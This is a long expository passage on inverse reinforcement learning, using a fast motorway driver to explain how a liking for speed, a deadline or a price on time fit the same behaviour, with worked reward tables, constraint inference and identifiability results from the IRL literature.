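# Inferring preferences from driving: does a fast driver like speed or have a time constraint?

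## A fast driver and two explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using an agent's behavior to infer what it wants. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. The name comes from machine learning, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question back to control theory in the 1960s and economics in the 1970s. The problem is difficult in all these fields because agents who want different things often behave alike.

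One weekday morning, a car travels along a motorway well above the speed of the traffic around it. It overtakes wherever there is room and leaves at the exit for the city centre. An observer has a recording of the whole drive, including the speed at every second, every lane change and the time of arrival. Two explanations fit everything in the recording. One is that the driver likes speed and wants to drive fast for its own sake. The other is that the driver has a deadline, such as a meeting at nine, so that arriving late brings a loss but arriving early brings no extra gain.

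If the same driver had no meeting to get to, but the car, road and light traffic were unchanged, a driver who likes speed would have as much reason to go fast as before, while one who only wanted to be on time would slow to the pace of the other cars, since speed burns fuel and risks a fine. A recording of this second day could therefore distinguish a liking for speed from a deadline, which the first recording could not do. Driving fast on both days would still not prove that the driver likes speed, because someone who wants to save time on every trip, meeting or no meeting, would do the same.

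### Reward, environment, policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on the problem, describes it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Ng and Russell give two uses for extracting one: learning a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

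Everything else in the decision problem is the environment, as in Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It consists of the possible situations, the actions, and what each action leads to. Steinhardt and Evans describe these for a car in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning. The situations are the car's possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the car's dynamics determine what each signal does. For the fast driver, the situation must also include the current time and the time of any appointment.

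A policy is what the agent does in each situation, possibly with probabilities. "Ten minutes behind schedule, clear lane ahead: accelerate" could be one entry in a driver's policy. Since a trip is a series of situations, a policy earns a series of rewards, and the agent's total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward one step later counts against the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high total. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function.

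In these terms, the two explanations are two reward functions. One gives points for every minute at high speed. The other gives nothing for speed and subtracts points for arriving after the agreed time. The driver's dislike of being late is part of the reward function and stays the same from trip to trip, while circumstances, such as whether there is a meeting that morning, may vary.

Inferring preferences from actions requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually that people's behaviour is roughly suited to what they want. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe how an observer can use this assumption. The observer assigns initial probabilities to the candidate reward functions, then updates them according to how likely each one makes the observed choices. Evans et al. also point out that people often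 don't meet the assumption, because they hold false beliefs or plan badly. A driver whose dashboard clock is fifteen minutes fast may race to a meeting they would have reached in time at an ordinary pace. An observer who relies too heavily on the assumption will conclude that the driver loves speed.

### Copying, predicting and acting for the driver

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the answer for.

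The least demanding aim is to copy the driver on the same trip, as a traffic simulation may need to do. For this aim, it doesn't matter whether the driver likes speed or is short of time, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows why. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, but that the learner doesn't know the weights. Adding up each feature over the expert's trips, with later moments discounted, gives a list of totals, μ_E. Multiplying each total by its weight and summing gives the expert's score, w · μ_E. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose own list, μ, lies within a distance ε of μ_E. The gap between the two scores, |w · μ − w · μ_E|, is then at most ε for any weights w of length at most 1. The learner therefore does about as well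 as the expert by the expert's own standard, whichever weights are the true ones. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true weights.

If speed and late arrival are among the features, the argument covers the fast driver. A copy that drives at the same speeds and arrives at the same minute matches the original on both features, so it does equally well whether the driver likes speed or had a meeting to get to. The copy has to be a policy, though. Abbeel and Ng note that replaying the recorded path would fail on a highway because the traffic is different every time.

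Predicting the driver's speed under other conditions is harder. An observer who has only recorded the speed on this road will expect the same speed on the free day, and will be wrong if the driver was hurrying to the meeting. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. He argued that people change their rules of behaviour when their conditions change, so a model fitted to the old behaviour stops working just when someone wants to know the effect of a change. Cao and colleagues conclude that valid predictions for a changed environment require the specific rewards the agent faces, not just any rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

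I think that is slightly too strong as a general rule.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow that a model without preferences can predict some effects of a change if the records already contain enough variation of the right kind. An observer with records of a hundred of the driver's free days can guess how the driver will behave on the next one without a theory of motives. When the records lack that variation, the model needs to include preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data could hardly show what a lower tax would do. In a 2022 study they describe, Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. In these simulations,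 a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

The third aim is to act on the driver's behalf, as a travel assistant or a self-driving car might. This can require the right explanation even when prediction does not. Both explanations predict the same fast drive on every weekday with a meeting, but they imply different ways to help. If the driver has a deadline, a good assistant suggests leaving twenty minutes earlier or taking a train that arrives at half past eight. If the driver likes speed, leaving earlier doesn't help, and taking the train means giving up a drive they enjoy.

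An assistant that cannot tell which explanation is true must still choose a plan. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods for doing this into three groups. Some pick any reward function that fits the behaviour and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli consider this too optimistic and cite experiments in which such methods often failed in new settings. Others choose the plan whose worst result across all the fitting reward functions is least bad, which can be overcautious. A middle group averages over the fitting reward functions, and Lazzati and Metelli propose their own version of this approach. For the fast driver, an average might favour leaving early and still taking the open road, which would be tolerable under either explanation but probably not the best plan for either.

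### Why a reward function should carry over

Copying behavior is simpler than IRL, so the main reason to learn a reward function is the hope that it will hold in new circumstances. Abbeel and Ng observe that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as more randomness in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it. The reward function still applies after the change, or at most needs to be extended to new situations.

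On a wet road, the copied policy would still choose the speed it learned for this stretch and hour in dry weather. A reward function that gives points for speed and takes many away for a crash has no term for rain either. But combined with a description of the longer braking distance, it yields a lower speed that the driver never demonstrated. Steinhardt and Evans give a more extreme example, in which it would be difficult to use the policies of people who drove in the 1930s to improve a self-driving car of 2016, although the task is similar.

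All this assumes the observer has inferred the right reward function. A wrong one carries over to new situations just as easily. If an assistant mistakes a driver's need to be on time for a love of speed, it will keep recommending the fast road on Sundays, when the driver is in no hurry.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, took up IRL largely because of this promise. Steinhardt and Evans credit Stuart Russell as the most notable proponent of using it to learn human values, eventually for artificial agents much more powerful than any person and with a much broader scope of action. Such agents would face situations in which nobody has ever shown them what to do. Writing the reward function by hand is also difficult. Abbeel and Ng list what a highway driver trades off, such as keeping a safe following distance, driving at a reasonable speed and not changing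 lanes too often, and admit that they could not confidently assign weights to these goals even though they can drive competently. Records of behaviour, however, are plentiful. Steinhardt and Evans consider IRL promising on the whole, but they repeatedly warn that nobody ever observes human values directly, so a system can predict actions well and still have the values wrong.

### Speed as an end and speed as a means

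The fast driver is a small example of that weakness. The driver may speed because they enjoy it or because they need to get to a meeting on time, in which case they may even dislike going fast. The recording shows that the driver found speeding worth its drawbacks, but not why. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of IRL, and they prove that no number of observations from a single environment is enough to do it.

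Steinhardt and Evans use an example to show how easily the mistake can go unnoticed. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that infers the goal can predict all 100, but small errors in its model of the plan may bring it below 99, making it less accurate than the system with the wrong explanation. Similarly, if 99 of a driver's 100 recorded trips are to meetings, a system that infers that the driver likes speed also predicts 99 correctly.

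One objection is that real behaviour is richer than this, and that how someone works or drives would reveal their goal. Steinhardt and Evans find the objection reasonable, but reply that a model closer to the underlying mechanism does not always predict better. Their example is language modelling at the time they wrote, when models that treated a sentence as little more than a chain of words had predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure.

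A driver can both enjoy speed and have a meeting at nine, and a reward function can include a term for each motive, with its own weight. On the free day, such a driver might slow down somewhat but still drive faster than the traffic. The observer then has to estimate how much each motive contributes.

Motives can also differ from trip to trip. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, mention a driver who tries to get to the store safely one day and rushes to work for a meeting on another. Their method gives each intention its own reward function, and alternates between estimating which intention lies behind each trip and fitting a reward function to each group of trips. This suits a driver whose aims really change, but if the driver simply dislikes being late, one reward function can explain both days because the meeting accounts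 for the difference. An observer who doesn't know about the meeting could easily infer two reward functions instead.

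## Writing down the explanations and what each predicts

To compare the explanations, an observer has to write each one as a reward function with numbers and work out what the driver would do if it were true, both on the recorded trip and on other trips. In a simple example, the motorway trip is 60 km long, and the driver can go at 90 km/h, the pace of the traffic, and take 40 minutes, or go at 120 km/h and take 30. The extra fuel and risk of driving at 120 km/h reduce the reward by 0.05 units per kilometre, or 3 units for the trip. The unit is arbitrary, as long as every gain and loss uses the same one.

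Three drivers face this choice. One likes speed, one has a deadline, and one wants to save time on every trip, whether or not there is a meeting to get to.

- Driver A likes speed and gains 0.1 units for every kilometre driven fast. A fast trip is worth 6 − 3 = 3 units and a slow trip 0.
- Driver B has a deadline and loses 10 units if the trip takes more than 35 minutes. A fast trip is worth −3 and a slow trip −10.
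- Driver C puts a price on time and loses 0.5 units for every minute of travel. A fast trip is worth −15 − 3 = −18 and a slow trip −20.

All three choose 120 km/h, by a margin of 3 units for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. Recordings of their drives would be identical.

The drivers choose differently in other circumstances. Each cell of the table gives a driver's choice, followed by its total and the total for the best alternative.

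| Circumstances | Driver A (likes speed) | Driver B (deadline) | Driver C (price of time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trip, 35 minutes allowed | fast: 3 against 0 | fast: −3 against −10 | fast: −18 against −20 |
| No deadline | fast: 3 against 0 | slow: 0 against −3 | fast: −18 against −20 |
| 45 minutes allowed | fast: 3 against 0 | slow: 0 against −3 | fast: −18 against −20 |
| 20 minutes already lost in a jam, 60 km still to go | fast: 3 against 0 | slow: −10 against −13 | fast: −28 against −30 |
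| A free train that takes 25 minutes | drives: 3 against 0 | train: 0 against −3 | train: −12.5 against −18 |
| A 90 km route, open at 120 km/h | takes it: 4.5 against 3 | refuses it: −3 against −14.5 | refuses it: −18 against −27 |

Surprisingly, B has no reason to hurry after the jam. The whole journey will now take at least 50 minutes, so B will miss the deadline anyway and would lose 3 units by hurrying, for no gain. This prediction depends on B's reward function subtracting a fixed 10 units for lateness, however late the driver is. But someone who has missed the start of a meeting usually wants to miss as little of the rest as possible. If B also lost 0.5 units for every minute after the deadline, saving ten minutes would be worth 5 units, and B would drive fast after the jam, as C does. To make "the driver has a deadline" a precise explanation, the observer therefore has to specify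 how many units the driver loses by being late and whether that loss grows with the delay.

Otherwise, the choices in the table don't depend on the exact numbers, as long as they fit the recorded trip. That requires only that A's liking be worth more than 0.05 units per kilometre, B's loss be more than 3 units, or the value C puts on time be more than 0.3 units per minute. The numbers matter when an alternative has its own cost. If the train fare were 4 units, C would still take the train, which saves 5.5 units before the fare, but B would save only 3 and go back to the car.

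If driving fast had no drawbacks, B would have no reason to slow down on a free day, so the observer could not rely on that day to tell B from A.

### A deadline that looks like a price of time

Real drivers can choose any speed, not just one of two. Suppose a driver is most comfortable at 90 km/h, and driving at another speed v costs k(v − 90)² units per kilometre, where k says how unpleasant or risky the deviation is. A driver who also puts a price of w units on every hour of travel pays w/v per kilometre for time, and so chooses the speed that minimises

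k(v − 90)² + w/v.

The minimum is where the derivative is zero, which gives

w/k = 2v²(v − 90).

At 120 km/h the right-hand side is 2 × 14,400 × 30 = 864,000, so a driver who values an hour at 864,000 times k units will drive at 120. Driver C values time at 0.5 units a minute, or 30 units an hour, so k is 1/28,800. The penalty for driving at 120 is then about 0.03 units per kilometre, which is not far from the 0.05 in the table.

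Now take a driver who puts no price on time but must cover the 60 km within 30 minutes. This driver would prefer 90 km/h, but 120 is the slowest speed that meets the limit, so they drive at 120 too. The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a charge of λ units for every hour over it, and then to find the λ that makes the driver meet the limit exactly. The total cost becomes

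60k(v − 90)² + λ(60/v − 0.5),

and setting its derivative to zero gives λ = 2kv²(v − 90). This is the earlier equation with λ in place of w, and at 120 km/h λ is again 864,000k. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. Economists call it a shadow price, because it measures what a little more time would be worth to the driver. On this trip, a deadline with a shadow price of 30 units an hour and a real price of 30 units an hour produce the same speed.

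If the time limit rises to 36 minutes, the deadline driver slows to 100 km/h and the shadow price falls to 200,000k, or about 7 units an hour. The driver with a real price of time stays at 120 km/h. Shortening the trip to 50 km while keeping the 30-minute limit has the same effect on the deadline driver, because 100 km/h is again fast enough. The other driver still goes 120 km/h, because the length of the trip doesn't appear in that driver's equation.

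A change in the cost of speed has the opposite effect. If a rough road surface doubles k, the driver with a price of time slows to about 108 km/h, because each minute saved now costs more. The deadline driver still has to arrive within half an hour and so stays at 120 km/h.

A limit affects behaviour only when it binds. With 45 minutes allowed, the deadline driver travels at a comfortable 90 km/h and the shadow price is zero. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this condition to infer unknown limits from demonstrations of robot control. In its equations, either the demonstrator is right at the limit or the multiplier is zero. If a driver travels at 90 km/h and arrives with time to spare, an observer can conclude that any deadline was no earlier than the arrival, but not when it was or whether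 there was one.

A limit can be exchanged for a penalty in many settings besides driving. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that maximises a reward r while keeping the expected total of some cost c below a threshold. With the right multiplier λ, the agent's behaviour also maximises r − λc with no threshold. An ordinary reward function can therefore reproduce that behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

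Liu and colleagues use a shortest-path problem to show how the two descriptions can predict different behavior in a new environment. The shortest path earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain place, while the second-shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second-shortest. An observer can explain this by assuming that the place is forbidden, or that passing through it carries a penalty of slightly more than 1, say 1.5. In a new environment, the path that avoids the place earns only 8. An agent that treats the place as forbidden still takes that path, but an agent with the penalty goes through the place, since 10 − 1.5 is more than 8.

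Driver B is like the agent with the penalty. B's penalty for being late is 10 units, so B will accept a penalty of at most 10 units to arrive on time. If ice raised the penalty for driving fast to 0.2 units per kilometre, the fast trip would carry a penalty of 12 units and B would rather be late. A driver with an absolute time limit would still drive at 120. The two behave alike on the recorded trip, and most people would describe both as having a deadline.

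Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learner can simplify the computation by putting the limit's effect into the reward function instead of representing the limit separately. They report a trade-off between this simplicity and how well the result generalises to new environments. In the driving example, the simpler description is good enough to reproduce the trip, but it gives the wrong speed once the meeting moves by six minutes.

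### Inferring the constraint instead of the reward

An observer who suspects a deadline can also look for it directly, as a limit on what the driver may do. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or inverse constraint learning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers the reward function of an expert who acts without constraints, whereas inverse constraint learning recovers the constraint an expert respects while maximising a reward the learner already knows (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025).

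Much of the later work builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). Its introductory example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. The general model contains neither restriction, and the aim is to find them by watching the car.

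Their method assumes noisily rational choice, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always, with probabilities that depend on how much better the options are. Specifically, the probability of a trip is proportional to e^R, where R is the trip's total reward. If C is a set of forbidden things, the probability of a permitted trip is

e^R / Z(C),

where Z(C) adds up e^R over all the trips that C permits. Forbidding a trip the driver would have found attractive makes Z(C) smaller and every remaining trip more probable. The method therefore looks for the constraint that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the driver actually did.

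Suppose the observer assumes the fast driver's reward depends only on fuel and risk. The slow trip is worth 0 and the fast trip −3, so a fast drive should happen less than 5 percent of the time. Adding the rule "arrive within 35 minutes" eliminates the slow trip and makes the recorded drive certain, about 21 times as probable as before. After a few recordings like this, the evidence for a deadline looks overwhelming.

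It looks overwhelming because the observer began by assuming that the driver doesn't like speed.

Scobee and Sastry's method stops adding constraints when the next one would improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 for their main results. They measure the match by KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. If every recorded drive is fast and the reward function contains only fuel and risk, a 35-minute limit improves the match by about 3. With Driver A's reward function, the improvement is only 0.05, so the method adds no deadline. With Driver C's, it is 0.13, just enough for the method to add a deadline that C doesn't have. Scobee and Sastry suggest generic reward functions as starting points, including minimising the time to the goal and minimising energy use. These two lead to opposite conclusions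 about a fast driver, because hurrying needs further explanation only if the driver is assumed to be minimising energy use.

Liu and colleagues say that researchers usually assume they know the reward because various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward removes much of this ambiguity. The assumption is reasonable for a robot whose task the designer has chosen, but much less so for the fast driver, because the observer is trying to find out whether speed belongs in the reward function.

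One way around this is to learn the reward function where the constraint is absent. Scobee and Sastry did this with 16 volunteers who walked across a room to a fixed goal. They learned a reward function from walks across the empty floor, then added an obstacle and recorded more walks. On a grid of one-foot squares, the method found the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others. The driver's free days correspond to the empty floor. Drives on those days would show whether the person likes speed or values saving time, and any extra hurry on meeting days would suggest a deadline. However, the observer would have to know which days were free, and an unreported errand would make the comparison unreliable.

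### What else these methods assume

Even with the right reward function, several constraints can fit the same behaviour. If any set of prohibitions is allowed, the most probable constraint forbids everything the driver didn't do. A driver recorded only at 120 km/h would then be forbidden to drive at any other speed. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only constraints on single states, actions or features and adding them one at a time. Liu and colleagues describe a broader preference in the field for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. This favours a plausible deadline over a long list of forbidden speeds, but it would also favour "never drive below 120", which is just as short and would lead to quite different advice on a free day.

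Scobee and Sastry also require every demonstration to respect the constraint. A single 38-minute trip would therefore rule out a 35-minute limit, even if the driver apologised for being late. Liu and colleagues distinguish such hard constraints from soft constraints, which allow some violations as long as the expected amount of violation stays below a threshold. A driver who tries to be late no more than one day in twenty has a soft constraint, and the observer would need many trips to estimate it.

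Another complication is that a deadline depends on how much time has passed. Scobee and Sastry leave constraints that depend on history to future work. Including the clock time in the description of the situation solves the problem for a simple deadline, because a method can then forbid being on the motorway at 9:01 like any other situation. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints from demonstrations that follow rules about time, and compares its method with older ones that can evaluate only one situation and action at a time. Rules about time could express a constraint such as "collect the child before going to the shop", which is hard to reduce to a list of forbidden places.

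The inferred constraint may also differ from the one the driver has in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that inverse constraint learning generally recovers a backward reachable tube, meaning all the situations from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just the failures. For a deadline, failure means arriving late. If a driver is 20 km from the exit with nine minutes left and the car can do only 120 km/h, the driver will be late, because the remaining distance takes ten minutes. A careful driver never gets into that situation, so the method marks it as forbidden. But in a car that can do 150 km/h, the same distance takes eight minutes and the driver can still arrive on time. The constraint learned from the slower car is therefore too strict for the faster one, even though the deadline is the same.

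Liu and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and others that doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' reward function. It treats only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours as safe, but the learner can do badly on new tasks because it rules out everything else. After watching only fast drives, it would have no basis for slowing down on a Sunday.

Others infer the reward and the constraint together. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) motivate this with city drivers. Some are aggressive and others cautious, and some want the shortest route while others prefer pleasant scenery, but all face the same speed limits and lane boundaries. The method groups the trips, estimates a reward function for each group, and adds a constraint only if it makes the trips in all the groups more probable.

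Shah and colleagues tested this on a small simulated grid, with ten trips by an agent that preferred grass and ten by one that preferred rocks. Neither agent ever entered the water, and the method correctly marked it as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither agent had visited. The test shows that differences between people can help separate tastes from rules. If drivers who want different things all avoid something attractive, a shared rule is a good explanation. Comparing drivers in this way helps identify a speed limit, but not a constraint on a single driver, such as B's meeting. Other drivers are still on the road after nine o'clock, so a method that looks for shared constraints would have to attribute B's hurry to taste.

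I think the most important assumption for the fast driver is that the reward function is known. The other difficulties make an inferred deadline less accurate, but a wrong reward function can lead us to infer a deadline that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Drivers with more than one motive

The three drivers are deliberately simple, and a real person may have some of each motive. Consider a driver who gains 0.04 units for every kilometre driven fast and loses 2 units for arriving after 35 minutes. The fast trip is worth 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 and the slow trip −2, so this driver goes fast. Without the deadline, the slow trip would be worth 0 and the driver would choose it. Without the liking for speed, the fast trip would be worth −3 and the driver would again choose the slow one. This driver goes fast only because both motives are present, so neither explains the drive on its own.

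This driver would make the same choices as B in every row of the table. They slow down on a free day, stop hurrying after the jam, take the train and refuse the longer route. An observer who concluded that the driver doesn't care for speed would be wrong, and would find out if the penalty for driving fast fell to 0.03 units per kilometre. The mixed driver would then go fast even on a free day, whereas B would still have no reason to.

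A strong liking can also hide a deadline. Someone with both A's liking and B's deadline makes the same choices as A in every row except the last, where they refuse the 90 km route because it would take 45 minutes and make them late, even though they'd enjoy the drive.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) offers a useful way to write down mixed motives by splitting the reward function into a part that stays with the person across all tasks and a part specific to the current task. In its example, a person has tasks such as getting coffee and driving to work during a working day, and cares about health, money, and moral and legal principles in all of them. For the mixed driver, the lasting part would contain the liking for speed and the aversion to risk and fuel costs, while the part specific to the trip would contain the penalty for arriving late to the meeting.

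Amin and colleagues assume that the observer knows the task-specific part and has to infer only the lasting one. Here, that means knowing that there is a meeting and how much being late for it matters. An observer who overestimates the loss from being late may explain the drive by the deadline alone and miss a real liking for speed. If the observer leaves the meeting out, they will attribute all the hurry to the driver's lasting character. Dividing the explanation into two parts shows which facts about the trip the observer has to find out, though not how much each motive contributes.

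### Impatience

A driver may also hurry out of impatience, which the discount factor γ represents. Suppose dinner at home is worth 60 units on arrival and the driver discounts by 1 percent a minute, so γ is 0.99. At the start of the trip, dinner is worth 60 × 0.99³⁰, or about 44.4 units, if the drive takes 30 minutes, and about 40.1 if it takes 40. Driving fast therefore gains about 4.2 units. The extra fuel and risk, spread over the half hour and discounted in the same way, take away about 2.6, so the driver goes fast.

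On this trip, the impatience has the same effect as a penalty of about 0.42 units per minute, close to Driver C's. But Driver C's penalty is the same for every trip, so Driver C would drive as fast to a chore as to dinner, while the effect of discounting depends on what happens on arrival. If dinner were worth only 30 units, the impatient driver would gain 2.1 units and lose 2.6 by arriving ten minutes earlier, and so would slow down. If the impatient driver were on the way to a chore that started as soon as they arrived, they would have a reason to dawdle, because discounting shrinks distant losses as well as distant gains.

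Many formal treatments exclude this explanation. Amin and Singh make the discount factor part of the environment, and Amin and colleagues assume that the observer knows it. This makes theorems easier to prove, but how much a person discounts the future is a fact about the person, and a recording of a drive doesn't show it. An observer who assumes a patient driver and watches an impatient one has to explain the hurry through the reward function. A time penalty of 0.42 units a minute would fit the drive home, but it would also lead the observer to expect the same speed on the way to the chore.

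## Checking whether the observations can decide

An observer with several explanations for a fast drive can check whether recording the same trip again could help decide between them. The observer supposes that there are unlimited recordings of the trip and asks which reward functions would still fit them. If a liking for speed and a deadline would both still fit, more recordings of that trip cannot show which explanation is correct.

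### All the rewards that fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. The condition assumes that the agent always takes a best action and that the observer knows the environment. In the form that Amin and Singh give, where rewards attach to situations, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when

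(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R is a list of numbers, one for each situation. Row s of the table P_a gives the probability of moving from situation s to each situation after action a. P_π is the corresponding table when the agent follows its policy. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and γ is the discount factor.

The expression is easier to read from right to left. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the discounted chances of being in each situation now, one step later, two steps later and so on. Multiplying it by R gives the value of each situation, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The bracket P_π − P_a compares where the agent's choice leads with where action a would lead. The condition holds if, in every situation, the agent's choice leads on average to at least as much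 value as any alternative.

Oh's university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this in a few lines. An optimal agent chooses the action that maximizes the present reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The present reward depends only on the agent's current situation, so it is the same for every action and does not affect the choice.

Because rewards attach to situations here, a liking for speed needs a situation of its own. Suppose there are three: driving slowly, driving fast and having arrived. In each step, a driver who chooses to go fast arrives with probability 0.8 and otherwise is still driving fast. A driver who chooses to go slowly arrives with probability 0.4 and otherwise is still driving slowly. Arrival is permanent, the discount factor is 0.9, and the driver always chooses to go fast. If driving slowly has a reward of 0, driving fast a reward of f and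 having arrived a reward of g, the condition reduces to

f + 4.35g ≥ 0.

Half of all possible pairs satisfy this. For example, with f = 1 and g = 0, the driver likes speed and doesn't care about arriving. With f = 0 and g = 1, the driver only wants to arrive. With f = −4 and g = 1, the driver dislikes speed but goes fast to arrive sooner. With f = 1 and g = −0.2, the driver likes speed enough to go fast despite being sorry when the drive ends.

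In a larger problem, each alternative action in each situation adds another inequality of this kind. If two reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, so does any weighted average of them. So if a liking for speed and a wish to arrive each fit the recordings on their own, every weighted average of the two fits as well.

The region always contains the constant reward (f = g = 0 in the example), because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that finds every situation equally good.

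The condition also assumes that the observer knows the driver's whole policy, but a recording shows only what the driver did in the situations that came up. Amin and Singh therefore count a reward function as consistent with a recording if at least one policy that agrees with the recording is optimal for that reward function. This makes the region larger. For example, if the driver was never stuck in a jam, the observer can assume whatever behaviour after a jam fits the reward function being tested.

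Many methods pick one reward function from the region by a rule of thumb. Ng and Russell's rule, as Amin and Singh describe it, prefers the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest total margin, after subtracting a penalty p for the size of the rewards. In the driving example, with f and g limited to values between −1 and 1, the rule maximises

0.22f + 0.98g − p(|f| + |g|).

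With p = 0.1, the result is f = 1 and g = 1, so the driver appears to like speed. With p = 0.5, the result is f = 0 and g = 1, so the driver no longer appears to like speed. The recordings are the same in both cases, and the observer chooses p. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes a more recent approach that estimates the whole region and postpones choosing a single reward function.

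### Differences of notation and differences of motive

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. One is representational unidentifiability, where reward functions differ only in how they are written. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the unit, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same constant to the reward for every situation gives the agent an amount it receives whatever it does. They prove that neither change affects optimal behaviour in any environment with the same situations. They remove this ambiguity by rescaling the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

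This kind is harmless only if the constant is added to every minute, including those after arrival. If an observer added 0.5 units only to each minute spent driving, Driver C would no longer lose anything by taking longer, and so would have no reason to hurry.

Amin and Singh put the constant reward, which makes an agent indifferent between all behaviours, in the same category. No number of experiments can rule it out, because an indifferent agent could behave in any way. Any method guaranteed to identify indifferent agents would also misclassify some agents who have preferences, so they only require a method to work for agents who are not indifferent.

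Experimental unidentifiability, the more serious kind, arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment but not in the observed one. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also gain a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

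The fast driver is a case of this second kind. Driver A goes fast even on a free day and Driver B doesn't, so changing the unit or adding a constant could not turn A's preferences into B's.

The resulting errors can be large. In simulations from 2016, Amin and Singh gave an agent a reward of 10 on one square of a ten-by-ten maze, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. They tried to estimate these rewards using 100 random mazes and a range of penalties. Each estimate used the agent's complete policy in a single maze. Even the best combination of maze and penalty left an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square.

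### What the frequency of fast driving adds

A driver who always takes the best option reveals which option is best, but not by how much. A noisily rational driver also reveals the size of the margin, through how often they choose each option. Suppose the three drivers of the worked example chose noisily, with the odds of a fast trip equal to e raised to the driver's margin. Their margins are 3, 7 and 2 units, so A would go fast on about 95 percent of trips, B on 99.9 percent and C on 88 percent.

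We still can't infer the motive from these frequencies. If A gained 0.167 units per kilometre from speed instead of 0.1, A's margin would also be 7 units, and A would go fast exactly as often as B.

Cao and colleagues work out in general what such frequencies leave open. Their agent is noisily rational and plans with its own noise in mind. They prove that every reward function that produces an observed policy has the form

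r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The left side is the reward for taking action a in situation s. On the right, π(a|s) is how often the agent chooses a in s, and τ is the noise parameter, where larger values mean more random choices. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. The function v gives the value of each situation, including the model's small bonus for varied choices.

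The observer can choose any v, and the theorem's formula will give one reward function that reproduces the observed behaviour. With n situations and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The choice frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each situation's value.

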